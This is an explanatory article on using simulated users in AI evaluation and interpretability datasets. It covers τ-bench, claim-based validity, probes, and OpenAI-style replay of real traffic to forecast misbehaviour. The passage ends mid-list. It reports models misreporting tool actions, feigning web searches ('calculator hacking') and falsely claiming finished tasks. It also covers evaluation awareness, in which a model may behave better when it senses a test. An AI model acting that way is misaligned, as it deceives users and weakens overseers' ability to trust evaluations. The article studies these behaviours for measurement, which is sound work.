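# When simulated users are valid stand-ins for real users in AI evaluation and interpretability datasets

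## Simulated users and what it means for them to be valid

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with an assistant, the model under test. Developers use simulated users to see how well assistants handle long conversations, and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, run experiments on similar conversations. No person takes part in these conversations, but the conclusions drawn from them are usually about people or how a model behaves with them. How far such a conclusion holds depends largely on what it claims.

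Simulated users are older than language models. Researchers first wrote them as sets of rules, to help train dialogue systems for tasks such as booking a flight. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes an early simulator that held a user goal (what the user wants) and an agenda of pending actions that determined its next move. Later simulators used neural networks, which learned user behaviour from data but needed enough of it and were harder to inspect, according to *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025). Builders can now instruct an ordinary assistant model to play a user (a prompted simulator) or fine-tune a model on real conversations to predict the user's next turn (a trained user model). *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) already identified the gap between simulators and humans as the major limitation of training dialogue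 systems with simulated users.

Cost is the obvious reason to simulate users, but Balog and Zhai (2023) give others in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*. Nobody can repeat a user study exactly on next year's system, because people learn from the first run. Tests on live traffic cover only systems that a company is willing to put in front of customers. With simulated users, a builder can run the same users against every new system, vary their behaviour at will, and test rare situations. *Sim4IA-Bench* (Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) also describes a privacy trade-off between publishing enough real user data to check simulators against and keeping those users anonymous.

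### One customer-service task from start to finish

In a simulated conversation, the simulated user receives a goal that the assistant does not see. The two models take turns until a stopping rule ends the exchange, and a grader scores the result. Stopping rules vary. For example, one simulator in *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing recommender systems, uses a separate prompt before every turn to decide whether to continue. A simulated user that stops too early cannot inspect the work and ask for corrections.

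*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) combines these parts in a test of customer-service assistants. Its retail half has 115 tasks in an invented shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The assistant gets a written store policy and software tools that read or change the shop's database. GPT-4 plays the customer and sees its own instructions and the messages so far, but not the assistant's tool calls.

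In one task, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who has received an order and wants to exchange the mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and the smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky, full-size keyboard with RGB lighting, Yusuf will take one with no backlight. In the instructions, Yusuf is also detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go.

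The simulated user gives the order number and says it wants to make a couple of exchanges. The assistant asks for an email address. The simulated user's instructions don't include one, so it declines to share it and offers a name and postcode, which are enough to find the account. When the assistant asks for the details of the exchange, the simulated user starts with the keyboard and leaves the thermostat for later. The assistant looks up the order and the catalogue, finds no keyboard that matches the request completely, and offers two that come close. The simulated user picks the one without a backlight and confirms. The assistant then calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone, and the order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested".

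The simulated user then brings up the thermostat. The assistant finds the one suitable model in stock, gets confirmation and calls the exchange tool again. The tool returns an error because only delivered orders can be exchanged, and this order no longer counts as delivered. The assistant hands the case to a human agent, and the conversation ends.

The grader is a short piece of code. It computes a reward

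$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions would have produced. The second is 1 only if the assistant's messages contain every piece of information the task requires, such as a refund amount. For Yusuf the correct action was a single exchange call covering both items. The database shows an exchange of the keyboard only, so the assistant scores 0. A score of 1 would not have settled everything either: an assistant that issues a return without first asking for confirmation breaks the store's policy and can still pass.

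Store policy allows one exchange call per order, and the assistant did not remind the customer to list every item first, as the policy requires. But the failure also depended on the customer raising the items one at a time. If the simulated user had described both at once, the assistant might well have put them in one call. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers don't know store rules either, and that handling this is the assistant's job. That seems right, and it shows that the failure can happen. But the benchmark score depends on how often real customers would cause it, which the reply doesn't establish.

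In another retail task, the simulated user does worse. Its goal is to exchange a medium-brightness desk lamp for a dimmer one. When the assistant asks for an email address, the simulated user makes one up from its user ID, and the lookup fails. Later the assistant lists two lamps, one medium and one low, and the simulated user picks the medium one. Yao and colleagues classify this conversation as an assistant error, though they also mention the simulated user's failure to check its choice of lamp as a limitation of the simulator. They traced four of the 40 failed GPT-4o conversations they reviewed to typos or ambiguities in the user's instructions.

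In exchange, the builder can cheaply repeat the same conversation many times, which few human volunteers would do. A retail conversation cost about 61 cents in 2024, including 23 cents for the simulated customer. Both sides' wording varies from run to run, so repeated runs of one task also measure reliability. GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task in all of eight attempts was below 25%.

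### Writing, rating, and fixed transcripts

In τ-bench the simulated user only writes messages. Other builders also have it rate the assistant afterwards, as a customer would in a satisfaction survey. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran τ-bench with 451 people in the customer's role and scored simulators on these two jobs separately. Of the 16 models in their main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku came closest to people's ratings but was furthest from their style of writing. A builder who has checked only a simulator's writing therefore knows little about how well its ratings match people's.

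Datasets also differ in whether the simulated user can respond to what the assistant being tested has just written. In a live simulation it can, but a fixed set of synthetic transcripts contains finished conversations, which a researcher can only feed to a model to observe what it does with them. Interpretability work often needs fixed transcripts because it compares a model's internal activity on known text. They are awkward for testing an assistant's conduct over many turns, because the next user message answers a reply that the new assistant may never give. Kruff and colleagues faced a related problem when they needed a system's replies to go between real users' queries. To make the conversation flow, they let the model that wrote the replies see the upcoming queries as well.

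### Validity belongs to a claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that the validity of a measurement depends partly on the claim it has to support, so we can't judge whether a simulator is valid without knowing what claim it is meant to support. For example, if a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, its score is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but the same score is weak evidence that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert.

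There is a rival view on which validity does belong to the instrument, for example because the thing measured causes the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard the two views as compatible and work with the claim-based one, which is also the more practical one for somebody building a dataset. They write the logic of a benchmark as

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

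where $M$ is the measurement, $I$ the inference someone wants to draw, and $A$ the assumptions that connect them. With simulated users, $M$ might be a success rate over a thousand synthetic conversations and $I$ a statement about real customers. The work is in $A$. Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure is to state the inference, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each, and then cut the inference down to what the evidence supports. Here much of that evidence has to come from a human reference set, meaning conversations with real people against which to compare the simulated ones.

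Five kinds of claim come up again and again, and they need different assumptions:

- A frequency claim is about how often a behaviour occurs: "This assistant mishandles 8% of customers' requests to exchange several items."
- A ranking claim is about which of two assistants is better: "Assistant A completes more exchanges than assistant B."
- A possibility claim is about whether a failure can happen at all: "This assistant can lock an order after exchanging only half of what the customer wanted."
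- A group claim is about how some part of the population fares: "Speakers of Indian English get as good a service as speakers of American English."
- A representation claim is about what a model represents internally: "This pattern of activity in the model tracks whether the customer is angry."

The possibility claim requires the least from the simulator. One conversation like Yusuf Rossi's is enough to support it, provided that a real person could plausibly have written the user's turns. The simulated users don't have to match real users on average. But ten thousand simulated conversations without a failure are little evidence that the failure is impossible if the simulator never writes the kind of message that triggers it.

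A frequency claim asks for much more. Write $S_{\text{sim}}(a)$ for assistant $a$'s true success rate with simulated users and $S_{\text{real}}(a)$ for its rate with real ones. The difference,

$$g(a) = S_{\text{sim}}(a) - S_{\text{real}}(a),$$

is the outcome gap. Running more simulated conversations gives a more precise estimate of $S_{\text{sim}}(a)$ and does nothing to shrink $g(a)$. The outcome gap is also distinct from the behavioural gap, the difference between what simulated and real users say and do. Simulated customers may be far too polite without changing a single database entry, while a small difference in when they mention the thermostat could change the score a lot.

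For a ranking claim some of this error can cancel:

$$S_{\text{sim}}(a) - S_{\text{sim}}(b) = [S_{\text{real}}(a) - S_{\text{real}}(b)] + [g(a) - g(b)].$$

If simulated users overstate the success rates of both assistants by 15 percentage points, the ranking stays the same. But if they overstate A's rate by 15 points and B's by only 5, and the real rates are 60% for A and 66% for B, the simulation shows 75% for A and 71% for B. A then ranks higher even though B does better with real users.

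Balog and Zhai offer a hopeful version of this argument, that comparing systems is less demanding than measuring their actual usefulness. They note that test sets for search engines have given fairly stable rankings despite incomplete judgments of which documents are relevant. But they also report that some search systems that won on static test sets brought no improvement when real users tried them. Whether the simulator's errors cancel out therefore needs checking for each pair of assistants. They may not cancel if, for example, the simulator favours one assistant. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated user to excuse one assistant's errors. This shifted the assistants' scores and ranks, and none of three existing methods for checking simulators detected the favouritism.

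The same researchers compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions. They measured how well each recovered a reference ranking of assistants, how closely its users as a group behaved like real users, and how faithfully it kept to each individual user's goals, constraints and manner. No simulator came first on all three. The one that best recovered the ranking was not the one that best resembled the users, which shows fairly directly that a dataset can suit one claim better than another.

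Claims about particular groups raise a further problem, because simulated users can match real users well on average but match some of them poorly. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulated users were the poorest stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A study of whether an assistant serves these speakers worse would therefore be using simulated users where they are least reliable.

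A representation claim reverses some of the requirements. A dataset in which exactly half the customers are angry would be no use for estimating how often customers get angry, but it would be sensible for studying how a model represents anger. For that purpose, the angry and calm conversations should differ in anger and little else. Making the conversations lifelike is neither necessary nor sufficient to achieve this.

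### Probes, distribution shift and evaluation awareness

The usual tool for representation claims is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. A researcher runs the model on labelled conversations, records a list of activations $h$ for each one, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the probe labels new conversations correctly, the activations carry information that separates the two classes, but it may not be the information the researcher had in mind. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that probes meant to detect truthfulness might instead pick up sentence properties such as negation. Synthetic conversations add opportunities for this mistake through artifacts, which are regularities that come from the model or prompt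 that wrote the text. For example, if the writing model gives every angry customer the same three phrases, a probe can succeed by detecting those phrases, which is called lexical leakage.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a method and the data it is later applied to. As Freiesleben and Zezulka describe it, the standard argument for predicting future performance from a test score assumes that the test cases are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution as future cases. Simulated conversations come from the simulator's distribution, so a probe can do very well on held-out simulated conversations and badly on real ones. The held-out score doesn't reveal this failure, because the training and test sets share the same artifacts.

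Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. A simulated user's messages may reveal the test, for instance by being too tidy. An assistant that recognises the test may behave better than it would with a customer, so failures that real users would run into might never appear in the simulated conversations. Also, if only the deceptive examples in a dataset look like tests, a probe trained on it may learn to detect the model's recognition of a test, and researchers may mistake it for a detector of deception.

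## Choosing between real conversations, recruited people and simulated users

Human-written messages contain none of a simulator's artifacts. Dataset builders can take them from recorded conversations with real users or recruit people to talk to the assistant for a study. Each source has drawbacks that simulated users avoid, so the choice depends on the claim the dataset is meant to support as well as the budget.

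Recorded conversations are cheap for a company that already runs an assistant. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a one-time infrastructure cost, after which the same kind of data and the same graders can be used for each new model. The company would have to pay recruited people for every conversation, and pay again whenever the assistant changes. Simulated users also cost a little each time.

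Recorded conversations raise the most serious privacy problem, because people didn't write them for a study and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a message. Recruited people can consent beforehand and use invented names and orders. A prompted simulator can be used without collecting anyone's data, though a trained user model may repeat details from the conversations it was trained on.

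With recorded conversations, a builder has no control over what users ask. Recruited people will pursue an assigned goal in their own words. Simulated users allow the most control, if the model follows its instructions. They also supply rare cases on demand, whereas a million recorded conversations would contain only about ten examples of a situation that arises once in 100,000. But the model generates the behavior in these simulated cases, and real people may behave differently.

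### Replaying real conversations through a new model

In a recorded conversation the user was answering some earlier assistant. Replay gets round this for one reply at a time, by giving a new model the opening of the conversation and letting it write what comes next. OpenAI does this before releasing a model and calls the method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

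1. Draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
4. Have a grading model check each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show one is the forecast of its rate after release.
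5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished a task it hadn't done. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and anything with a file attached, so even a set this large covers only part of what users do.

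The best-known result is that replay predicted the direction of change better than a baseline of challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the baseline 54%. The forum post announcing the paper presents these as GPT-5.4 results. But in the appendix, Williams and colleagues show that they are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, pooled over three releases, and that only four of the 13 changes belong to GPT-5.4. Three of the baseline's six misses were about extremism, where the challenging prompts drew no unsafe replies from any of the models and so gave no direction. If we include smaller changes, replay got 20 of 27 right and the baseline 16. Of the nine that belong to GPT-5.4,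 both got seven right.

So replay probably is better at spotting large changes, which matter most for a release decision, but 13 cases are not many.

The team preregistered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved its replay software and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts beat rate estimates from the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team doesn't count this as confirmation, because it corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

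A much simpler baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had, was harder to beat. Replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed, and that replay came closer in eight of the 11 categories with large changes. That is a reasonable explanation of the result, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which categories will change a lot.

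### How large the errors were, and where they came from

OpenAI reports that the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or a little under 7. Some forecasts were much better than the simple baseline. For example, GPT-5.2 misreported what its tools had done in 65 of every 100,000 replies. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would do so in 198, and the real figure was 207.

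The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own traffic. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate of a misbehaviour when model $X$ replies to openings from model $Y$'s conversations, and $r(X)$ for the real rate after $X$'s release. Then

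$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the full error of the forecast. The first factor on the right compares old openings with new ones, so it includes any change in users' messages and in the assistant turns before them. The second factor compares replay with real use on the same model's traffic, so it includes differences in the surrounding software, and it can partly cancel the first.

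Most of the largest errors came from the software. Without the errors it caused, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. A rate can therefore be wrong by a factor of 20 even when every user message is genuine. A benchmark with a perfect simulated user could go wrong in the same way if its imitation of the product were crude.

### How often models recognise a replayed conversation

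Real openings should contain few signs that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this by showing complete conversations to a separate instance of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was ordinary use or an evaluation. It classed 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as evaluations. The figure was between 98.9% and 100% for traditional tests, which were coding tasks, difficult question sets, and staged scenarios designed to elicit scheming or cheating. The model seems to have relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". In some of the real conversations it misjudged, users were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

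A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested when it isn't asked. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests.

This is good evidence for replay, but it covers the easiest case. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations, so the earlier assistant turns were in its own style, whereas a candidate model has to continue from another model's turns. The traditional tests also didn't include a customer-service benchmark like τ-bench, so the figures near 100% don't measure how often a model would recognise a carefully built simulated user.

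Results for a newer model are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original conversations. Several models had produced the original conversations, so some of the difference may come from Astra mentioning tests more readily in any setting. OpenAI gives more weight to a comparison in which a judging model saw a real and a replayed version side by side. The judge mistook the replayed version for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

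### What replay leaves out

This form of replay produces only one reply. Suppose Yusuf Rossi, the τ-bench customer with a keyboard and a thermostat to exchange, were a real person, and a shop replayed his conversation from the message about the thermostat. By then the old assistant has exchanged the keyboard and locked the order, so the new assistant starts with a mistake it might not have made. If the shop starts the replay earlier, a careful assistant might ask whether he has anything else to exchange, but there is no recorded answer because the old assistant never asked.

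Williams and colleagues simulated further turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. That result is plausible for misbehaviour that a grader can see in a single reply, such as a false claim to have searched the web. It is much weaker evidence about failures that build up over a conversation.

Tools create a similar difficulty, because the files and web pages in a recorded conversation have often changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding work, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge mistook the replayed version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% once the imitating model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only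 access to network services. Anyone building such a replay therefore needs far more than the text of the chat. Small faults can also matter for evaluation awareness. According to a reply under the forum post, tool errors and unexpectedly edited files prompt a model to wonder whether it is being tested, in real use as well as in replay.

Very rare behaviour stays unmeasured. If a failure has probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is

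$$1 - (1 - p)^n,$$

which reaches 95% when $n$ is about $3/p$. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would need about 30 million replays, and a single sighting would still be a poor estimate of its rate. In its own experiments OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Old openings also contain few requests for things that only the new model can do, and a larger sample of them wouldn't help.

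Replay can still find a failure that the original conversations didn't contain. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. The researchers showed this only in retrospect and for one fairly common behaviour, so they treat it as limited evidence that the search would find others.

### Public conversations for people without private data

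Few people outside an AI company can replay its traffic. The best-known public substitute is WildChat, a set of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Other public collections differ in who took part and what they asked. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use. The WildChat rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for rates from OpenAI's recent private data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

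That is better than I would expect from chats two or three years old, but it's a weak basis for choosing between two particular models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines where WildChat fails, using five OpenAI models. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agentic work, such as false claims about tools or background tasks. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% were only a greeting, so the sample contained little to provoke such failures.

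Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with fully synthetic conversations. They used a judging model to check for misaligned behaviour in the replies of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. This is encouraging for using synthetic conversations to rank models. But as they note, both methods may be measuring general quality, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about the serious misbehaviour that Petri is meant to measure.

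### What recruited people cannot show

Unlike replayed conversations, recruited people can respond to the assistant being tested, for as many turns as needed. They also misread questions, lose patience and make typing errors without being told to. A drawback is that they are usually playing a role.

A participant playing Yusuf Rossi doesn't own the keyboard and loses nothing if the exchange fails. A real customer might argue for half an hour over $80, or give up after two messages because they have to leave. The participant has no such reason to persist or quit, but may want to finish quickly if the study pays per conversation. Their satisfaction rating is also based on a purchase they didn't make.

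The instructions also give participants a clear goal, while real customers may be unsure what they want or have lost the order number. Because the builder assigns the goals, the builder also decides what share of participants want to exchange two items. Recruiting more participants makes the estimate more precise for that mix of goals, but the shop's customers may have a different mix.

This limits what a reference set of human role-players can establish. If simulated users behave just like recruited people given the same written goals, the simulator is a good stand-in for people playing customers, but not necessarily for real customers.

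Participants act much less when they bring their own tasks, which is roughly how WildChat's free access worked. The data still depends on who volunteers and what they are willing to reveal. Sheahan and Carroll expected that people who had agreed to publication might share fewer sensitive conversations.

### Matching the source to the claim

The five kinds of claim favour different sources:

| Claim | Recorded conversations | Recruited people | Simulated users |
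|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Best source for behaviour common enough to appear in the sample | Weak if the builder assigns the goals | Weak until checked against real use |
| Ranking | Good for single replies, if both assistants get the same openings | Good over many turns, but small samples can't separate close rivals | Cheap, but only sound if errors cancel |
| Possibility | Convincing when a failure appears, but slow for rare ones | Convincing, but expensive to search with | Best for searching, if a person could plausibly have written the user's turns |
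| Group | Useful if the records show who belongs to the group, which privacy filtering may prevent | Usually best, because the builder can recruit from the group | Risky, since quality varies between groups |
| Representation | Good for testing a probe, but hard to label and control | Useful for small sets of controlled contrasts | Good for making matched examples, with a risk of artifacts |

A shop that wants to launch a refund agent, but has no record of customers using it, can sensibly start with simulated users. Replaying old support chats would work badly, because refunds depend on a database that has since changed and the failures that matter take several turns. With simulated users, the shop can vary the order in which customers mention items and check the database after each conversation for refunds that break its policy. To estimate a failure rate near 8% to within two percentage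 points, it would need about 700 conversations, which would cost roughly $430 at τ-bench's 2024 prices. That margin covers only chance variation with these simulated users, so the shop should give the same goals to perhaps 200 recruited people before quoting the rate to anyone. If the agent failed with 15% of them instead of 8%, a sample of that size would probably reveal the difference. The shop can measure the rate for real customers after a limited launch.

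A company that wants to estimate how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use should replay conversations from its own traffic. It should first replay the current model on that model's own conversations, because a mismatch with the known rate would reveal faults in the software before they distort a forecast. It should also prefer recent conversation openings, because Williams and colleagues found that rates often moved more within one release than between two. With 200,000 replays and a true rate of 20 in 100,000, the company would expect 40 cases, and chance alone could shift that count by about 30% either way. Four times as many replays would halve that percentage but would not reduce errors from the software or from changes in use. An outside researcher can replay WildChat conversations instead, but should report rough magnitudes and exclude agentic behaviour.

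Neither real conversations nor recruited people work well for studying rare crisis conversations in which somebody gradually reveals thoughts of suicide. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, or about 26 cases in the sample of 700,000 conversations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also notes that usually no single message in such conversations reveals the danger, so replaying one reply may miss how the assistant handled the messages leading up to it. Recruiting people in crisis would be wrong, and actors can only portray a crisis as they imagine it.

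That leaves simulated users for the many-turn test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists mental-health benchmarks with "Adversarial User Simulations" among its safety tests. A builder should have clinicians judge whether a person in crisis could have written the simulated user's messages, and should also replay the openings of real conversations where the law and the users' consent allow it. If the assistant then gives dangerous advice, that is good evidence that it can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens in real use.

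## Building a simulated user

The builder of a simulated user has to choose a model to write its messages. The usual choices are a prompted simulator, a prompted simulator with a profile of a real person's habits, and a trained user model. The builder also decides how quickly the simulated user reveals its goal and when it ends the conversation. These decisions can determine whether an assistant passes. In one τ-bench task, an exchange for the simulated customer Yusuf Rossi failed partly because he raised the two items one at a time.

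### Prompting an assistant model

To build Yusuf as a prompted simulator, a shop would go through four steps:

1. Write down the goal: the order number, the two items, the acceptable substitutes, and anything else the assistant might ask for.
2. Add rules of conduct, such as keeping messages short.
3. Choose a signal with which the model ends the conversation, and set a maximum number of turns in case it never does.
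4. At each turn, show the model its instructions and the messages so far, and pass only its reply to the assistant.

The rules of conduct mostly guard against known faults. A prompt in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) tells the model to reveal information gradually, to admit when its instructions don't contain an answer, and not to copy the instructions' wording. The rule about missing answers might have stopped the τ-bench customer with the desk lamp from inventing an email address. The rule against copying reduces lexical leakage, because a simulator that copies its instructions repeats the same phrases in every conversation about the same goal. *PersonaForge* (2026) adds rules to ask one question per turn, check the assistant's numbers and code, and never mention being an AI.

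Builders also have to choose a model to play the user. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) chose Claude Sonnet 5 after five experts rated the realism of six candidate models in ten scenarios without knowing which model was which. It then used the same simulated-user model and prompts to test every assistant, which is good practice. But expert ratings measure what experts find realistic, and a habit that looks normal in one conversation may be very odd if it appears in all of them.

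### How much of the goal to reveal

A simulated user's goal can contain too little detail or too much. *Flipping the Dialogue*, which describes the trained user model UserLM, found that a simulator can't be steered towards a task without a goal, and that it merely repeats the instructions when the goal is complete. The paper therefore used short summaries that leave out the specifics. But the model may fill the gaps in a vague goal with invented requirements, so Microsoft's model card for UserLM recommends making goals as detailed as possible.

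These two pieces of advice conflict, and I think the choice between them should depend on the grader. If the score comes from a database check or code tests, the goal has to contain every fact they depend on. For open-ended chat, where details such as an exact order number don't matter, a short summary gives more variety.

The designer must then decide how readily the simulated user reveals the details. VagueBench, a benchmark in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), is at the strict extreme. Its simulated user reveals a hidden detail only when the assistant's question matches it in meaning. If the assistant asked how much the user wants to spend, the simulated user would reveal only the budget.

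Real users are more forthcoming than VagueBench's simulated user, but less so than most prompted simulators. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated conversations of up to six turns. Real users conveyed 56% of their goal in the first message, while two prompted simulators conveyed 70–77%. VagueBench's user is a sensible choice for ranking assistants by how well they ask questions, but it would give a poor estimate of how often vague requests cause failures, because it withholds details that many people would mention unasked.

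Telling a simulated user to reveal information slowly doesn't always work. *SpokenUS* (2026) reports that instructing a small speech model to reveal at most one or two details per turn had almost no effect. The model still ran out of new details within five turns, whereas human speakers kept adding them throughout. Larger models may follow such an instruction better, but a builder can also enforce the pace with software. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) splits each task into short fragments and tracks which ones the user has revealed and which remain. The simulator returns each message with the number of the fragment it contains. On turns that require a new fragment, the software checks the message and, if it fails, sends the stored fragment word for word. This guarantees that the assistant eventually gets the information, but it occasionally produces a message that no person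 wrote or would write.

A simulated user may need information that it should never reveal. In the maths tasks of *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulated user has the correct answer so that it can judge the assistant's work. It may point out a wrong step, but it may not quote the answer or hint at it. An assistant could do well with this user by guessing until the user stops objecting, but a student who needs help usually can't tell a right answer from a wrong one so reliably.

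Users' goals can also change during a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses simulated users who make six changes over seven turns, revealing details, revising earlier ones and switching to a different request. Assistants' accuracy fell as the number of changes grew. This is a useful stress test, but the experimenters chose the rate of change. Estimating how often these failures happen with real users would require knowing how often they change their minds.

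### When the user should stop

People often leave a conversation without saying goodbye, but prompted simulators tend to keep going. In Gul and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended only 22% of its conversations with the agreed signal, and GPT-5.6 Sol ended about half. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B ended 91%, so a more capable model won't necessarily do better.

The opposite fault is more damaging in customer service. A simulated Yusuf might approve the keyboard exchange and send the stop signal in the same message, before the assistant has made the exchange. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a fix for this in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The new instructions tell the simulated user that approving an action doesn't complete the task, and that it should wait until the assistant reports the outcome.

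Most builders also set a maximum conversation length. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) stopped conversations after five user turns, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. That is reasonable for typical chat but would hide failures that only appear later.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) imitates people who give up by setting a random limit on how many questions each simulated user answers before demanding the result. The chance that a question is the last one answered grows as the conversation goes on, and on average the user answers about two thirds of the questions an assistant could ask. The researchers chose this pattern because it seemed plausible, but a builder with logs of real conversations could fit it to when people left.

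A simulated user can also continue the conversation until it gets a satisfactory answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) simulates a user with an ambiguous question who either accepts the assistant's answer or corrects it. The researchers compared the simulated user's decisions to accept answers with those of human annotators, and others building simulated users could do the same.

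The same experiment shows how much a stopping rule can matter. When the conversation ended with the assistant's first answer, the assistant asked up to 5.6 questions before reaching its best result. When the user could reply with a correction, it did about as well with a total of two to four questions and corrections. Someone who measured only the first version might have overestimated how many questions the assistant needs to ask.

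### Giving the model a real person's habits

Without further guidance, prompted simulators tend to be polite and orderly, so many builders add a personality, as τ-bench did when it described Yusuf as detail-oriented. But models differ greatly in how they act out such descriptions. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as the τ-bench customer. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just said it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the benchmark's behavioural instructions and 514 without.

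The exaggeration also affected scores. When the researchers removed the behavioural instructions and kept the task facts, the assistant completed more retail tasks with all six simulated customers, by as much as 16.7 percentage points. A benchmark's difficulty can therefore depend on how the customer model interprets its behavioural instructions, and scores from different customer models aren't comparable.

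RealUserSim replaces these adjectives with habits taken from real people. Zhu and colleagues built its profiles as follows:

1. They filtered 3.2 million WildChat conversations down to 21,637 in English, each with GPT-4o as the assistant and at least three substantial turns. These came from 7,311 people.
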